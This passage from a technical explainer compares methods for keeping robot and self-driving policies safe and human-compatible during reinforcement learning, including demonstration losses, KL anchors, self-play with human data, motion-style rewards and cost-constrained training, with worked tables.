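The KL penalty has a ceiling, but a demonstration loss doesn't, because it includes −log π(*a*|*o*) for every demonstrated action, which grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Suppose 95% of demonstrations go round the laptop and the shortcut earns an extra reward *D*. The shortcut's share *q* then settles where

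*D*/β = 0.95/(1 − *q*) − 0.05/*q*

| *D*/β | Shortcuts with the KL penalty | Shortcuts with the demonstration loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 51% | 69% |
| 5 | 89% | 81% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |

The demonstration loss yields sooner to a small bonus, but it prevents a large one from eliminating the detour. It does this only in scenes like those in the demonstrations, and fifty recordings from one tidy table may not include a laptop.

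### Learning to drive among people

Driving researchers, unlike those who studied robot arms, have measured whether a machine is still compatible with people after practice. Many simulated cars learn by self-play, in which copies of one policy practise against each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) explain in *Learning existing social conventions via observationally augmented self-play* that when several conventions work equally well, self-play may settle on one that people don't use.

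Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A policy trained against copies of itself (self-play) can score perfectly by always keeping left, even though it would crash into human drivers who keep right. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that adding a small amount of imitation made self-play much more likely to settle on the existing convention.

GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, learned to drive in an orderly way without any human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated world to do this. In effect, its engineers wrote much of the desired behaviour into the reward.

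Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first cloned a policy from a little recorded driving, then penalised the self-play policy for differing from it. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) had taken the same approach on a much smaller scale. Cornelisse and colleagues trained the newer policies for the equivalent of about 60 years, then tested them among cars that replayed recorded human journeys.

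| Human driving used in training | Collisions that were the policy's fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and further data made little difference. A policy trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. However, the human data roughly doubled how often the car left the road. Half an hour of driving includes few near misses with the kerb, so a policy cloned from it may be a poor guide there. The other cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, so the test measures how well a policy fits in with recorded traffic, not how real drivers would respond to it.

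The penalty has the same mathematical form as the demonstration loss, but Cornelisse and colleagues apply it in situations that the policy reaches during practice. The penalty can therefore preserve a habit in scenes that nobody recorded, if the cloned policy behaves sensibly in them.

Half an hour of careful coffee-carrying may not be enough for a household robot. In driving, human data can establish which side of the road to use, and the reward then maintains that convention because a car that switches sides crashes. But the reward doesn't keep the robot taking the detour around the laptop. Conventions for handing over tools or passing people in a corridor are more like the driving convention, because people react when a robot breaks these conventions.

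Human data may also teach caution. In one example, the policy without human data squeezed through narrow gaps in traffic, while the one with human data waited for others to pass. The penalty for collisions also favoured waiting, but it was the same for both policies.

### Rewarding movement that looks human

Instead of penalising departures from a particular policy, engineers can reward a robot for moving like a person. *AMP* (2021) does this for simulated characters, using what it calls an adversarial motion prior. One network learns to tell recorded motion clips from the character's own movements, and the character earns a style reward for movements that the network can't distinguish from the clips. The total reward has the form

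*r* = *w*₁*r*(task) + *w*₂*r*(style)

where the weights set how much style matters. The clips don't need labels, and they needn't show the task. Nobody has to work out in advance which clip the character should follow at each moment, because training selects and blends them.

A style reward could preserve the slow, level way people carry a full mug without anyone having to describe it. But AMP scores only short stretches of body motion, so a careful sweep of the arm would earn the same style reward whether it passed over a laptop or went around it. An engineer could add nearby objects to the network's input, but the clips would then have to show people moving around those objects.

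The character also only has to resemble some of the recorded movement. If a robot can earn the full style reward by always carrying mugs briskly, the reward doesn't encourage it to keep the slower manner people use near children. And if the clips include people swinging cups over keyboards, that counts as human style too.

### Putting a limit on harm

Engineers who can name a harm in advance can write it into the training objective. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each kind of harm a cost and searches for the policy π that maximises

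*J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward, *J*꜀ is the expected total cost and *d* is the limit. The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into an adjustable penalty, which gives the Lagrangian

*J*ᵣ(π) − λ(*J*꜀(π) − *d*)

Training raises λ when costs exceed the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when they don't:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*꜀ − *d*))

Here η sets how fast λ changes. For the mug, the cost could be 1 whenever coffee passes over the laptop, with a limit of 0.01 per delivery. In the earlier example based on RECAP's reward, the shortcut scored 90 points better on average, so λ would rise to about 90, which cancels that advantage. The engineers have to decide how many shortcuts are acceptable, but they don't have to guess the penalty needed to stay within that limit.

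Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this in *SafeVLA* to a VLA that moves around and handles objects. They first defined the safety requirements, then deliberately provoked many kinds of unsafe behaviour, trained the policy under cost limits and tested the result. Provoking unsafe behaviour matters because a robot can't learn to avoid unsafe behaviour that never occurs in training. *SafeVLA* reports that the cumulative cost from safety violations fell by 83.58%, so about a sixth remained, while task performance rose by 3.85%.

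#### Where cost limits fall short

The limit applies to an average. A robot that carries coffee over a laptop once in a hundred deliveries meets a limit of 0.01, even if that one delivery ruins the laptop. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the standard methods don't guarantee safety on any single run, and that approximation errors can push even the average over the limit. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot acts, as SafeMimic's checks did.

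The standard penalty also reacts late, because λ rises only after costs have exceeded the limit. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a vision-language model to look for signs of danger before a crash in a simulated car race. On the hardest track, the full method kept costs within the limit in four of five runs and earned a return of about 32. Standard constrained methods earned almost nothing, but so did ordinary RL with no constraint. The weak race reward is therefore a likelier explanation than Tetteh and Fleming's, which is that the constrained methods collapsed to meet the constraint. One constrained method that also got a reward from the vision-language model earned 51, but exceeded the limit.

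Other researchers try to anticipate harm from robots that handle objects. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs that a video model predicts from the VLA's proposed actions, which could help with accidents too rare for the robot to encounter while practicing. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates from camera images which situations the robot can still get out of safely. It pursues reward in those situations and concentrates on recovery when the robot is close to leaving them. It reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 0.13 higher.

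ShieldVLA also uses a vision-language model to score scenes against a written rubric, so engineers don't need to label the harms in each moment by hand. The model might recognise that coffee above a phone is as risky as coffee above a laptop. But the rubric still has to cover that kind of risk, and vision-language models have judged norms poorly before.

### Unnamed precautions and bad habits

Keeping a robot close to its base policy can protect precautions nobody has thought of, but it protects useless habits just as well. Suppose that in 95% of attempts the base policy keeps coffee away from laptops, keeps it away from phones and pauses needlessly before lifting the mug. Dropping any of these habits earns the same bonus *D*, and the engineers have set a cost limit of 1% for laptops only. The table uses the KL penalty.

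| Training | Coffee over a laptop | Coffee over a phone | Needless pause remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak anchor (*D* = 5β) | 89% | 89% | 11% |
| Strong anchor (*D* = β) | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| Weak anchor and cost limit | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| Strong anchor and cost limit | 1% | 13% | 87% |

The cost limit fixes the problem that the engineers named but doesn't help with the phone. The strong anchor helps with the phone, but the robot keeps pausing, and removing the pause was one of the reasons for practising. No value of β both helps with the phone and removes the pause.

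Engineers can partly avoid this problem by using a different anchor for each part of a task. RLT does a simple version of this, leaving the VLA unchanged for carrying the plug and using practice to change only the insertion. This works when the precautions and the fumbling happen at different moments. It wouldn't protect a precaution within the insertion, such as easing a connector in to avoid bending its pins, and the insertion is where RLT's robot learned to press and wiggle.
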